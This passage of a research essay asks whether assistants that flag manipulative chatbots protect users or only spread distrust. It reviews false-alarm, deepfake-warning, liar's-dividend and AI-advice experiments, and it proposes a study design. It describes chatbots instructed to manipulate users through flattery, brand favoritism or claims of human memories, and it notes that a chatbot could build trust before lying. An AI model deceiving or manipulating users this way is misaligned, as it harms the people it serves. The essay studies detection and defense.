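People may eventually ignore a detector that is often wrong. Researchers who study industrial alarms call this the cry-wolf effect. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity in order to miss as few emergencies as possible. Most of the alarms are then false, so operators trust them less and respond more slowly and less often.

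Frequent false alarms don't always reduce compliance. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes simulator studies in which drivers followed collision warnings less when false alarms were common, and others in which the false-alarm rate made little difference. In its own experiment with false alarms, people ignored both the more and the less reliable warnings. How people interpret alerts may also matter. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that compliance falls most when people treat alerts as yes-or-no predictions and those predictions repeatedly fail.

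People can learn to ignore false alarms about obstacles in the road or volcanic eruptions because they can see that the danger never came. A person who receives a false manipulation flag may never find out that the chatbot was honest. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found in experiments that people adjusted to the quality of an adviser's help only when they learned the correct answers. Without that feedback, users might keep believing a detector's false alarms.

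Smith and colleagues measured belief in a single session, so they don't know whether DISARM's protection would last or whether people would get used to the flags. After repeated false alarms, users would either learn to ignore the flags and lose their protection against manipulative chatbots, or go on trusting the flags and keep discounting honest chatbots.

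## If the user ends up doubting everything, has the defense succeeded?

Usually the defense has succeeded only in a narrow sense. A user who doubts everything has not adopted the belief the manipulator was pushing, but they may know less than they did before the conversation, which is what some manipulators want. Doubt can still be better than deception if most of what the user hears is unreliable.

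### Four goals that come apart

A defender might want to stop the change the attacker intended, restore the user's earlier belief, lead the user to an accurate belief, or preserve the user's ability to judge. If the user started out well informed, a perfect defense achieves all four goals, so they are easy to confuse.

Suppose a saver is 90% sure, correctly, that her pension fund is sound. A chatbot tries to convince her that the fund is about to collapse so that she will move her money. Her assistant warns her about the chatbot, and she ends up with no idea whether the fund is sound. She leaves her money where it is, so the attack failed, but her belief about the fund is less accurate than it was before.

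Suppose a patient wrongly believes that two medicines are safe together. A pharmacy's chatbot uses scare tactics about the combination, which really is dangerous, to sell him a more expensive drug. His assistant exposes the tactics, which blocks the attacker and restores his earlier belief but leaves him in danger. The partisan notice that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested did similar harm with an honest chatbot, because it kept people closer to their mistaken beliefs.

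A user can also have accurate beliefs without good judgement. If an assistant always tells them which statements are false, their beliefs will be accurate, but they may be unable to spot false statements without it. A user with good judgement, meanwhile, might recognize every trick in a sales pitch and still buy the product because they want it.

An accurate belief may not even stop the attack. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment with deepfakes, which are realistic videos, images or recordings that someone has faked with AI. Fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe fake videos of politicians, but they did not repair the damage to the politicians' reputations. (The bad feelings had largely faded by the end of the week.)

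A doubtful user who has only become stricter about what to believe can still judge claims, but one who considers every claim as likely to be false as true has lost that ability.

### What confusion costs

One way to compare confusion with deception is to score each belief by its squared error:

squared error = (belief − truth)²

Here belief is the probability the user gives to a claim, and truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect belief scores 0 and the worst possible belief scores 1.

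Suppose manipulation has lowered a user's belief in a true claim to 0.3, and a warning raises it to 0.5. The same warning makes the user doubt other true claims, which they had believed with 0.9 confidence.

| True claim | Belief before the warning | Belief after | Squared error before | Squared error after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one under attack | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.25 | −0.24 |
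| Each of the others | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.09 | +0.08 |

Three of the other beliefs cancel the gain, and a fourth leaves the user worse off overall.

In practice, some of the user's other beliefs will be false, and doubting those helps. Lowering confidence in a false claim from 0.9 to 0.7 improves the score by 0.32, enough to offset the same drop for four true claims. If nine in ten of the claims the user believes at 0.9 are true, doubting them worsens the score by an average of 0.04 per claim, and six claims cancel the original gain.

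The drop of 0.2 is also larger than the effects of warnings in the news experiments. Clayton and colleagues' general warning lowered belief in true headlines by 4% of the scale's range. If we treat that as a fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.86, the losses on 25 true beliefs cancel the gain. That is still not many, because a general warning can affect everything a person reads.

The number of drops in true beliefs that would cancel the gain also depends on the scoring rule. If we measured the plain distance between belief and truth, a single drop from 0.9 to 0.7 would be enough. On a logarithmic score, about two such drops would be needed. Like plain accuracy, all these scores count every belief equally unless the defender gives some more weight.

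### The success condition

Philosophers have asked a similar question about physical self-defense. On the usual view, a defender may harm an attacker only if the harm is necessary to avert the threat. Harm that cannot avert the threat is not necessary for averting it, so harmful defense seems to need a reasonable prospect of success. In 2008 Daniel Statman examined a stricter version of this *success condition*, under which the defense must actually work. Under that version, someone whose defense fails was not justified in harming the attacker, but is usually excused.

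Statman thought the success condition led to an absurd result. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) retells, men who want to kill Wayne have surrounded his shelter. He could shoot one or two before the others killed him, but he almost certainly could not save himself. The condition therefore seems to require him to surrender. Statman answers that Wayne's resistance does achieve something, because it defends his honor.

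Other philosophers dispute this answer. In *Necessity and Liability* (2016), Joseph Bowen argues that honor cannot justify substantial harm that is otherwise unnecessary. Bowen adds that a defender who fights back to express something must explain why harming the attacker expresses it better than a harmless alternative. Edmund Flanigan instead defends futile resistance as a fitting protest against the wrong.

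Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, rejects the success condition altogether. He argues that self-defense means resisting an attack, whether or not the resistance works. A woman who bites and scratches a rapist is defending herself even if she knows she can't stop him. Husak (2018), in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*, quotes a modest requirement from Suzanne Uniacke, that the defender must at least believe the force can fend off the threat "to some extent".

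A warning that replaces deception with confusion meets the condition if the threat was that someone would talk the user into a harmful decision. If the threat was the loss of an accurate belief, the warning succeeds only in part. When manipulation lowers a user's belief in a true claim from 0.9 to 0.3, the squared error rises by 0.48, and a warning that raises the belief to 0.5 removes half of that increase. That partial success would satisfy Uniacke's requirement but probably not Statman's strict version.

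One could also borrow Statman's argument about honor and say that a user who refuses to follow a manipulator keeps some dignity, even if their beliefs are no more accurate. But Wayne shoots only at the men who are trying to kill him, while a warning that spreads doubt also harms the user and people who have told the truth.

### Harm to honest speakers

A culpable attacker has no right to complain about necessary defensive harm, because his attack made him *liable* to it. Harm to an innocent person must instead be justified as the *lesser evil*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the good achieved must then substantially outweigh the harm, and many people think the victim deserves compensation.

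When a warning about manipulation leads a patient to ignore a doctor's accurate advice, the doctor loses credibility without having done anything to deserve it. If we count this loss as harm to an innocent person, the warning has to do much more good than harm, not barely break even on squared error.

The encyclopedia also describes a case similar to a false alarm, in which a homeowner hears on the news that a murderer has escaped. The murderer's innocent twin rings her doorbell because his car has broken down, and she aims a shotgun at him, mistaking him for the murderer. Her mistake is reasonable, but the twin still has a right to safety. Likewise, an assistant can have good evidence for flagging an honest message, but the speaker will still lose credibility.

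A general warning is only partly comparable to a false flag. Nobody has a right to be believed, so speakers may have no complaint if an accurate warning that deception is common makes listeners more cautious. Falsely flagging a particular speaker as manipulative seems more like a wrong. But a general warning may do more damage in total because it affects so many speakers.

Dropping the success condition would not solve this problem. Steinhoff thinks defenders may be harsh with aggressors, but he bases the necessity requirement on the duty to take fair precautions for innocent people. So someone who accepts Wayne's last stand can still object to a careless warning.

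Scale may matter too. As Uniacke explains in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success* (2014), just war theory explicitly requires a reasonable prospect of success, while the prevailing view is that a person may defend themselves even at poor odds. She defends this difference and traces it to assumptions about political authority. A company that shows a warning to millions of people seems closer to a government than to Wayne, because it makes the decision for others. (Not everyone accepts the requirement even for war. Lang, in *Against the Odds*, points out that a small country's resistance to a powerful invader may be unwise but hardly seems immoral.)

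Several philosophers also hold that a third party may defend someone only if that person consents, or at least has not refused. A user could reasonably choose an assistant that errs on the side of doubt. In doing so, the user consents to the harm to their own beliefs, but they can't consent on behalf of the honest speakers they end up doubting.

### Attackers who want confusion

If an attacker wants to lower a user's confidence in a true claim from 0.9 to 0.5, a warning that leaves the user at 0.5 has not stopped the attack. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron argue in *Deep Fakes* (2019) that authoritarian leaders can benefit from this kind of doubt, because when people lose faith in what they see and hear, power goes to those whose opinions are most prominent.

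Chesney and Citron also introduced the term *liar's dividend*. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake. Chesney and Citron predict that the dividend will grow as the public learns more about deepfakes, so education meant to protect people would also help liars.

The liar may benefit even without convincing anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a military commander on trial who claims that a video of him giving an unlawful order contains cloned audio. The claim can help him procedurally even if the judges eventually reject it.

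Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the idea in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants read about or watched real scandals, mostly involving politicians' offensive remarks. Some then saw a statement in which the politician falsely claimed the story was misinformation. One version appealed to uncertainty about what is true, and another rallied supporters against the politician's opponents.

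When people had read about the scandal, the false claims raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. In the first experiment, the claims reduced the share of people opposing the politician from 44% to 32–34%. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile. When people had watched the scandal on video, the claims failed to raise support in three of four tests.

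In the fifth experiment, people were asked directly whether the politician had made the remarks. When the politician didn't respond, 44% believed the remarks were real, compared with 35% or 36% after a false claim. The false claims increased "unsure" answers more than disbelief, so the liars benefited mostly by confusing people. The earlier experiments used a less clear question and found no reliable change in belief.

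It is less certain that talk of fakery is what helped the politicians. Claiming misinformation was not significantly more effective than simply denying the accusation, so liars may have had much of this benefit long before deepfakes existed. The claims also left trust in the media no different from when politicians stayed silent, which is some evidence against generalized skepticism. Schiff and colleagues also found that a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim could remove the gain.

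These experiments varied what politicians said, not how much the public knew about deepfakes, so they do not directly test Chesney and Citron's prediction. One hint in its favor is that the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between February 2021 and November 2022, and blaming opponents did raise support after a video in the later experiment. But that experiment also took place just after an election and recruited people through a different survey company.

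In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol falsely claimed that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined 105 of the most popular replies to his statement and found that 91.4% expressed distrust of it and 1.9% expressed trust. Many people argued that the recording, with its inside jokes and overlapping voices, was too sophisticated for the AI of the time, an argument that weakens as AI improves. Others cited Ardol's reputation. People who reply to a politician online may not be typical of the public.

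### Warnings about deepfakes

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested warnings about deepfakes. In 2020 they showed some Americans a video with a notice directly above it that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. The notice did not label the video itself as fake.

In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real video and half saw a deepfake version. On a seven-point scale, the warning increased belief that the video was a deepfake by 0.5 points among people who saw the deepfake and by 0.73 points among people who saw the real video. The difference between these effects could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the warning helped people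 tell the deepfake from the real video.

The second experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The 1,925 participants all knew his party, so the clip was likely to surprise them. The table shows how people responded to the statement that the video was a deepfake.

| Response | Deepfake of the actor, no warning | Deepfake of the actor, warning | Real Romney clip, no warning | Real Romney clip, warning |
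|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | 43.7% | 25.7% | 29.9% | 24.8% |
| Neither | 32.1% | 38.9% | 45.9% | 40.6% |
| Agreed | 24.2% | 35.4% | 24.2% | 34.6% |

Warned people called the real Romney clip fake about as often as they called the deepfake of the actor fake. The warning also reduced the share who were undecided about the Romney clip, so some people adopted a new false belief rather than suspending judgement. Warned people were also 14.1 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion, although he had.

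Ternovski and colleagues suggest that voters who believe fake videos become misinformed, while those who disbelieve real ones become uninformed. But their results show that disbelief can misinform people too.

Because the notice appeared directly above the video, many people may have taken it as a comment on that video. In that case, it worked much like a false alarm. Political deepfakes were also uncommon in 2020, and more of this doubt is justified as they become more common.

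### When suspending judgement is right

A user who can't tell honest messages from manipulative ones may be right to believe neither, as the Bayesian model showed. Squared error gives a rough idea of when. Someone who gives every claim a probability of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 on each. Someone who gives every claim a probability of 0.9 has a lower average error if more than 70% of the claims are true, and a higher one if fewer are.

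Users often don't know which side of that line they are on. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that criminals' use of AI for scams and fraud is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited.

High stakes strengthen the case for caution. Suppose a user gets a message that appears to come from their bank, and the change it offers will save them $100 if the message is genuine but cost them $10,000 if it is a fraud. Acting on it is worthwhile only if the chance of fraud is below about 1%, so a user who is 97% sure it is genuine should still call the bank before acting.

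This user still thinks the message is probably genuine but is holding off on acting on it. They can be just as careful without deciding that banks, newspapers and doctors are all equally untrustworthy. High stakes therefore justify checking before acting, but not a defense that makes the user less accurate.

Another advantage of doubt, if it is temporary, is that a doubtful user may check the facts, whereas a deceived user has little reason to keep looking for the truth. DISARM's flags may have allowed such checking, since users' confidence did not fall. But Mohamed worries that people who think everything on social media is false will stop checking facts.

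Some decisions also can't wait. If parents suspend judgement about whether a vaccine is safe and so leave their child unvaccinated, they have done what an anti-vaccine campaigner wanted without believing anything the campaigner said.

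## How could an assistant protect a user without spreading distrust?

An assistant is less likely to spread distrust if it helps the user find out what is true as well as what to doubt. It could point to the exact words that are manipulative, supply evidence the user can check, confirm accurate statements, or show which earlier advice proved right. Each method has some experimental support, but no experiment described here shows that any of them protects people from a manipulative chatbot without weakening their belief in an honest one.

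### Specific flags with reasons

In the news experiments, tags on single headlines did less harm than general warnings. Specific warnings about chatbots haven't shown the same advantage so far. Orchinik and Rand found that naming the chatbot's position had no detectable effect beyond that of a general warning, but their specific warning covered the whole conversation, and a flag can be much narrower.

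DISARM highlights a single phrase, partly because someone who tried an early version wanted to see "the part that was manipulative". This could keep users from distrusting the rest of the reply, but Smith and colleagues did not test whether it does.

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested flags from an imperfect detector that had only the text of the conversation. They had 150 Americans plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to manipulate the user in 10 of its 28 replies, for example by flattering them, favoring a brand or claiming to have human memories. For one group of 30 people, an animated dog beside the chat barked when the detector flagged a reply as manipulative. The dog named the suspected type of manipulation and asked a question about the reply, and people could dismiss the question.

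This group followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% in a group with no dog. For example, only 13% chose a hotel that the chatbot praised despite its higher price and lower ratings, compared with 50% of those with no dog. Another group, which had to write an answer to the dog's question before continuing, followed 63.0% of the recommendations. That rate did not differ reliably from either other group's.

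On average, the detector missed 1.3 of the 10 planned manipulations in the first group and flagged 4.1 of the other 18 replies. About a third of its flags were therefore false alarms, though this estimate may be slightly off because the chatbot departed from its instructions in a few replies. If only 5% of replies had been manipulative, about five in six flags would have been false alarms.

The flags worked despite these errors, but we don't know how they affected people's response to honest advice. The chatbot also offered choices in its honest replies, and the 53.7% figure doesn't include those choices. Comparing how often people turned them down with and without the dog would show whether false alarms did any harm.

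Afterwards, everyone took a misinformation test and rated their trust in AI. Average scores did not differ significantly between the groups, which is weak evidence against generalized skepticism. With 30 people per group, the margin of error on the misinformation test was about eight percentage points, and we can't tell from an overall score whether people doubted more of the true items.

The dog also changed what people did but didn't make them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Everyone could mark suspicious messages themselves, but 80% never marked a manipulative one, and none of the interventions reliably changed this.

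### Evidence the user can check

In the Bayesian model, independent evidence restores belief in true claims that a warning has discredited. An assistant that gives users such evidence should therefore do less harm than one that only warns them.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, describe research in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories by presenting factual counterevidence. The effect disappeared when the chatbots had to persuade people without it. This suggests that the facts changed people's minds, but the research concerned false beliefs, so it doesn't show whether evidence also protects true ones.

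Evidence may not help if checking it is too much work. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI advice only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. They also cite research in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. A manipulative chatbot can write a convincing explanation too, so an assistant would do better to link to a source the chatbot doesn't control.

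Bo and colleagues measured responses to good and bad advice separately. The table shows how often people followed GPT-4o's advice on the law school questions when it differed from their own answer, and the d' calculated from those shares.

| Version of the advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
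| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| With reasoning but no final answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

When the final answer was left out, people had to work through the reasoning themselves. On these questions, they followed significantly less bad advice. They also followed less good advice, but that drop could be due to chance. But when people estimated the number of objects in a jar, the same method did little more than make them distrust advice in general. The share who moved at all toward good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved toward bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. People had to finish the calculation themselves to get GPT-4o's estimate, and some may not have bothered.

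Bo and colleagues asked participants not to look anything up, so the experiment tested whether people could follow an argument, not whether they would check a source. The results are also a reason not to rely on how sure users feel. On the law school questions, people's confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they made the right decision.

### Vouching for accurate content

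As well as flagging problems, an assistant could tell the user when a statement is accurate.

Capraro and Celadin (2022) provide the closest evidence in *I Think This News Is Accurate*. They changed the wording of the button people use to share news. In each of their first three experiments, about 550 Americans saw 12 true and 12 false headlines. The table shows how many percentage points each message added to or subtracted from the proportion of headlines people wanted to share, compared with a plain button.

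| Experiment | Message on the button | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Remember that it could be fake news" | −2.8 (not significant) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| 1 | "I think this news is accurate" | −7.7 | +16.3 |
| 2 | "Remember that it could be fake news" | −5.1 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| 2 | "I think this news is accurate" | −8.9 | +6.7 |
| 3 | "Think if this news is accurate" | −9.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |
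| 3 | "I think this news is accurate" | −13.3 | +6.3 (p = 0.056) |

Only the message that had people vouch for the news increased sharing of true headlines. The main results held in a fourth experiment that showed headlines without their sources.

These experiments measured what people would share, not what they believed. The button may have worked by turning a question about sharing into one about accuracy, which people are better at answering. Participants also did the vouching themselves, so the results don't show what happens when an assistant does it for them.

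An assistant's endorsement would carry the same risks as a fact-check. People may believe false claims that the assistant calls true, and avoid accurate claims that it hasn't checked. An assistant that vouches for claims should therefore make clear which ones it hasn't checked. It could also copy the button more directly by asking users whether they think a claim is accurate before they act on it, though this remains untested with chatbots.

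### Feedback on earlier advice

People could also learn whom to trust by finding out whether earlier advice was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Cameron Jones and colleagues, describes four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments the adviser was always an AI.

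The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, and an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the table shows how often it persuaded them.

| Experiment | Participant's first answer to the last question | Told the right answers? | Helpful record | Unhelpful record |
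|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

The adviser's record mattered only when participants learned the right answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 48% of participants in the third experiment to give up a correct answer. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

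Feedback can also make people easier to mislead. In the third experiment, the adviser's last answer was always wrong, so a previously reliable adviser talked the 67% out of a correct answer, even though they had started out 95% confident on average. A manipulative chatbot could exploit this by giving good advice until it had something to gain from lying.

In the first experiment, the adviser's last answer was right about half the time, so the effect on true claims could be measured. Compared with a helpful record, an unhelpful one reduced the adviser's effect on people's confidence more when its last answer was true than when it was false (p = 0.042). This resembles the tainted-truth effect, although it is reasonable to distrust an adviser that has been wrong four times. The result is also tentative, because how often people changed their answers showed no detectable difference of this kind.

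These experiments show a limit of any warning that leaves users to sort true statements from false ones. The instructions in the first two experiments included a warning that "The advisor may not always be correct" and a request to think critically. Without feedback, participants still followed the unhelpful adviser as often as the helpful one, even though they rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often.

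Prior knowledge helped only when people were confident. Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over one arguing for a falsehood when people were 90% confident in their first answer. At 50% confidence, the advantage was about one point. People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, and there they are least able to tell good arguments from bad ones. A warning that makes these users more cautious without giving them new information can only make them more cautious about everything.

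Participants also struggled to tell accidental mistakes from deliberate deception. Even after feedback on four wrong answers, they rated the two as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). People who are warned about manipulation have to make the same distinction.

A protective assistant could provide some of the missing feedback by recording a chatbot's claims and reporting later which ones proved right. This would work for a delivery date or a sports result, but many political and personal questions never get a clear answer, and financial advice may take years to prove wrong. The evidence that feedback is necessary comes from students at one American university, who earned nothing extra for being right and had all their conversations in one session.

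### The cost of letting the assistant judge

If users can't sort true claims from false ones, the assistant could do it for them. Rani and colleagues studied how this might affect people's own judgement. Over four weeks, 67 people in the United States and Britain took part in three sessions. In each, they judged whether news items with pictures were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone.

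The chatbot raised people's accuracy on the items they discussed with it by about 21 percentage points. But when they then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Accuracy on real items stayed about the same, and nearly all of the decline came from people accepting more fakes, which is the opposite of generalized skepticism.

The experiment had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so boredom or fatigue could explain the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, a drop that could be due to chance. Any dependence may therefore have been temporary. Before the experiment, the researchers had removed the items the chatbot misjudged, so participants had good reason to rely on it.

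The chatbot's approach may matter too. In an exploratory analysis, people judged fake items better on their own after conversations in which the chatbot asked guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29). An assistant that asks questions might preserve more of users' judgement, but it would protect them less well if they didn't know the answers.

### A fair test

A fair test would randomly assign people to talk to chatbots with or without a protective assistant, and both groups would talk to honest and manipulative chatbots. The topics would need known answers that most participants are unsure of. The manipulative chatbots should also make some true statements, as real ones would, so that researchers can see whether correctly flagging manipulation makes people doubt those statements too.

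The proportion of manipulative chatbots should be realistic. Each person might have 20 conversations over several weeks, only one with a manipulative chatbot, so that they experience false alarms as often as they would in ordinary use. A second version with equal numbers of honest and manipulative chatbots would show how the assistant performs where manipulation is common.

The assistant should use a real detector that works from the text alone and makes errors. Detectors are more likely to flag honest messages that sound manipulative, which people may distrust even without a flag. To isolate the effect of a false alarm, the researchers could hide some of the flags at random and compare honest messages whose flags were shown with those whose flags were hidden.

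Before revealing which chatbots were manipulative, the researchers should measure:

- how many true and false claims people accept, reported separately
- how confident people are in each answer
- how much they believe true and false stories from named newspapers that the assistant never mentioned

They should repeat these measurements a month later, without the assistant. Ratings of trust in AI would also be useful, but they can't replace measures of belief, because the labels that Ibrahim and colleagues tested lowered trust in a flattering chatbot without clearly reducing its influence.

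The table shows two invented results that would look identical in an experiment with only false claims.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70% | 50% | 0.52 |
| Assistant: protection | 70% | 25% | 1.20 |
| Assistant: mere distrust | 44% | 25% | 0.52 |

The assistant protects people if they accept fewer false claims, still accept the true ones, and stay as confident in those as people without an assistant. Their belief in true stories from the unrelated newspapers should not fall either. A month later, they should be at least as good at telling true claims from false ones as people who never had the assistant. If they accept fewer claims of both kinds and d', the measure of how well they tell the two apart, stays the same, the assistant has only spread distrust. If they also believe the true newspaper stories less, the distrust has become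 generalized skepticism.

A real result would probably fall somewhere in between, so the researchers should decide in advance how much loss of belief in true claims they would tolerate. Suppose 5% of claims are false and the assistant cuts acceptance of those from 50% to 25%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the harm outweighs the benefit once acceptance of true claims falls by more than 1.3 percentage points. Ruling out a loss of that size would take about 15,000 judgements of true claims in each group, or 750 people judging 20 claims each. In practice it would take more, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If believing a falsehood is ten times as bad as rejecting a truth, the tolerable loss rises to 13 points, and a much smaller experiment would suffice.
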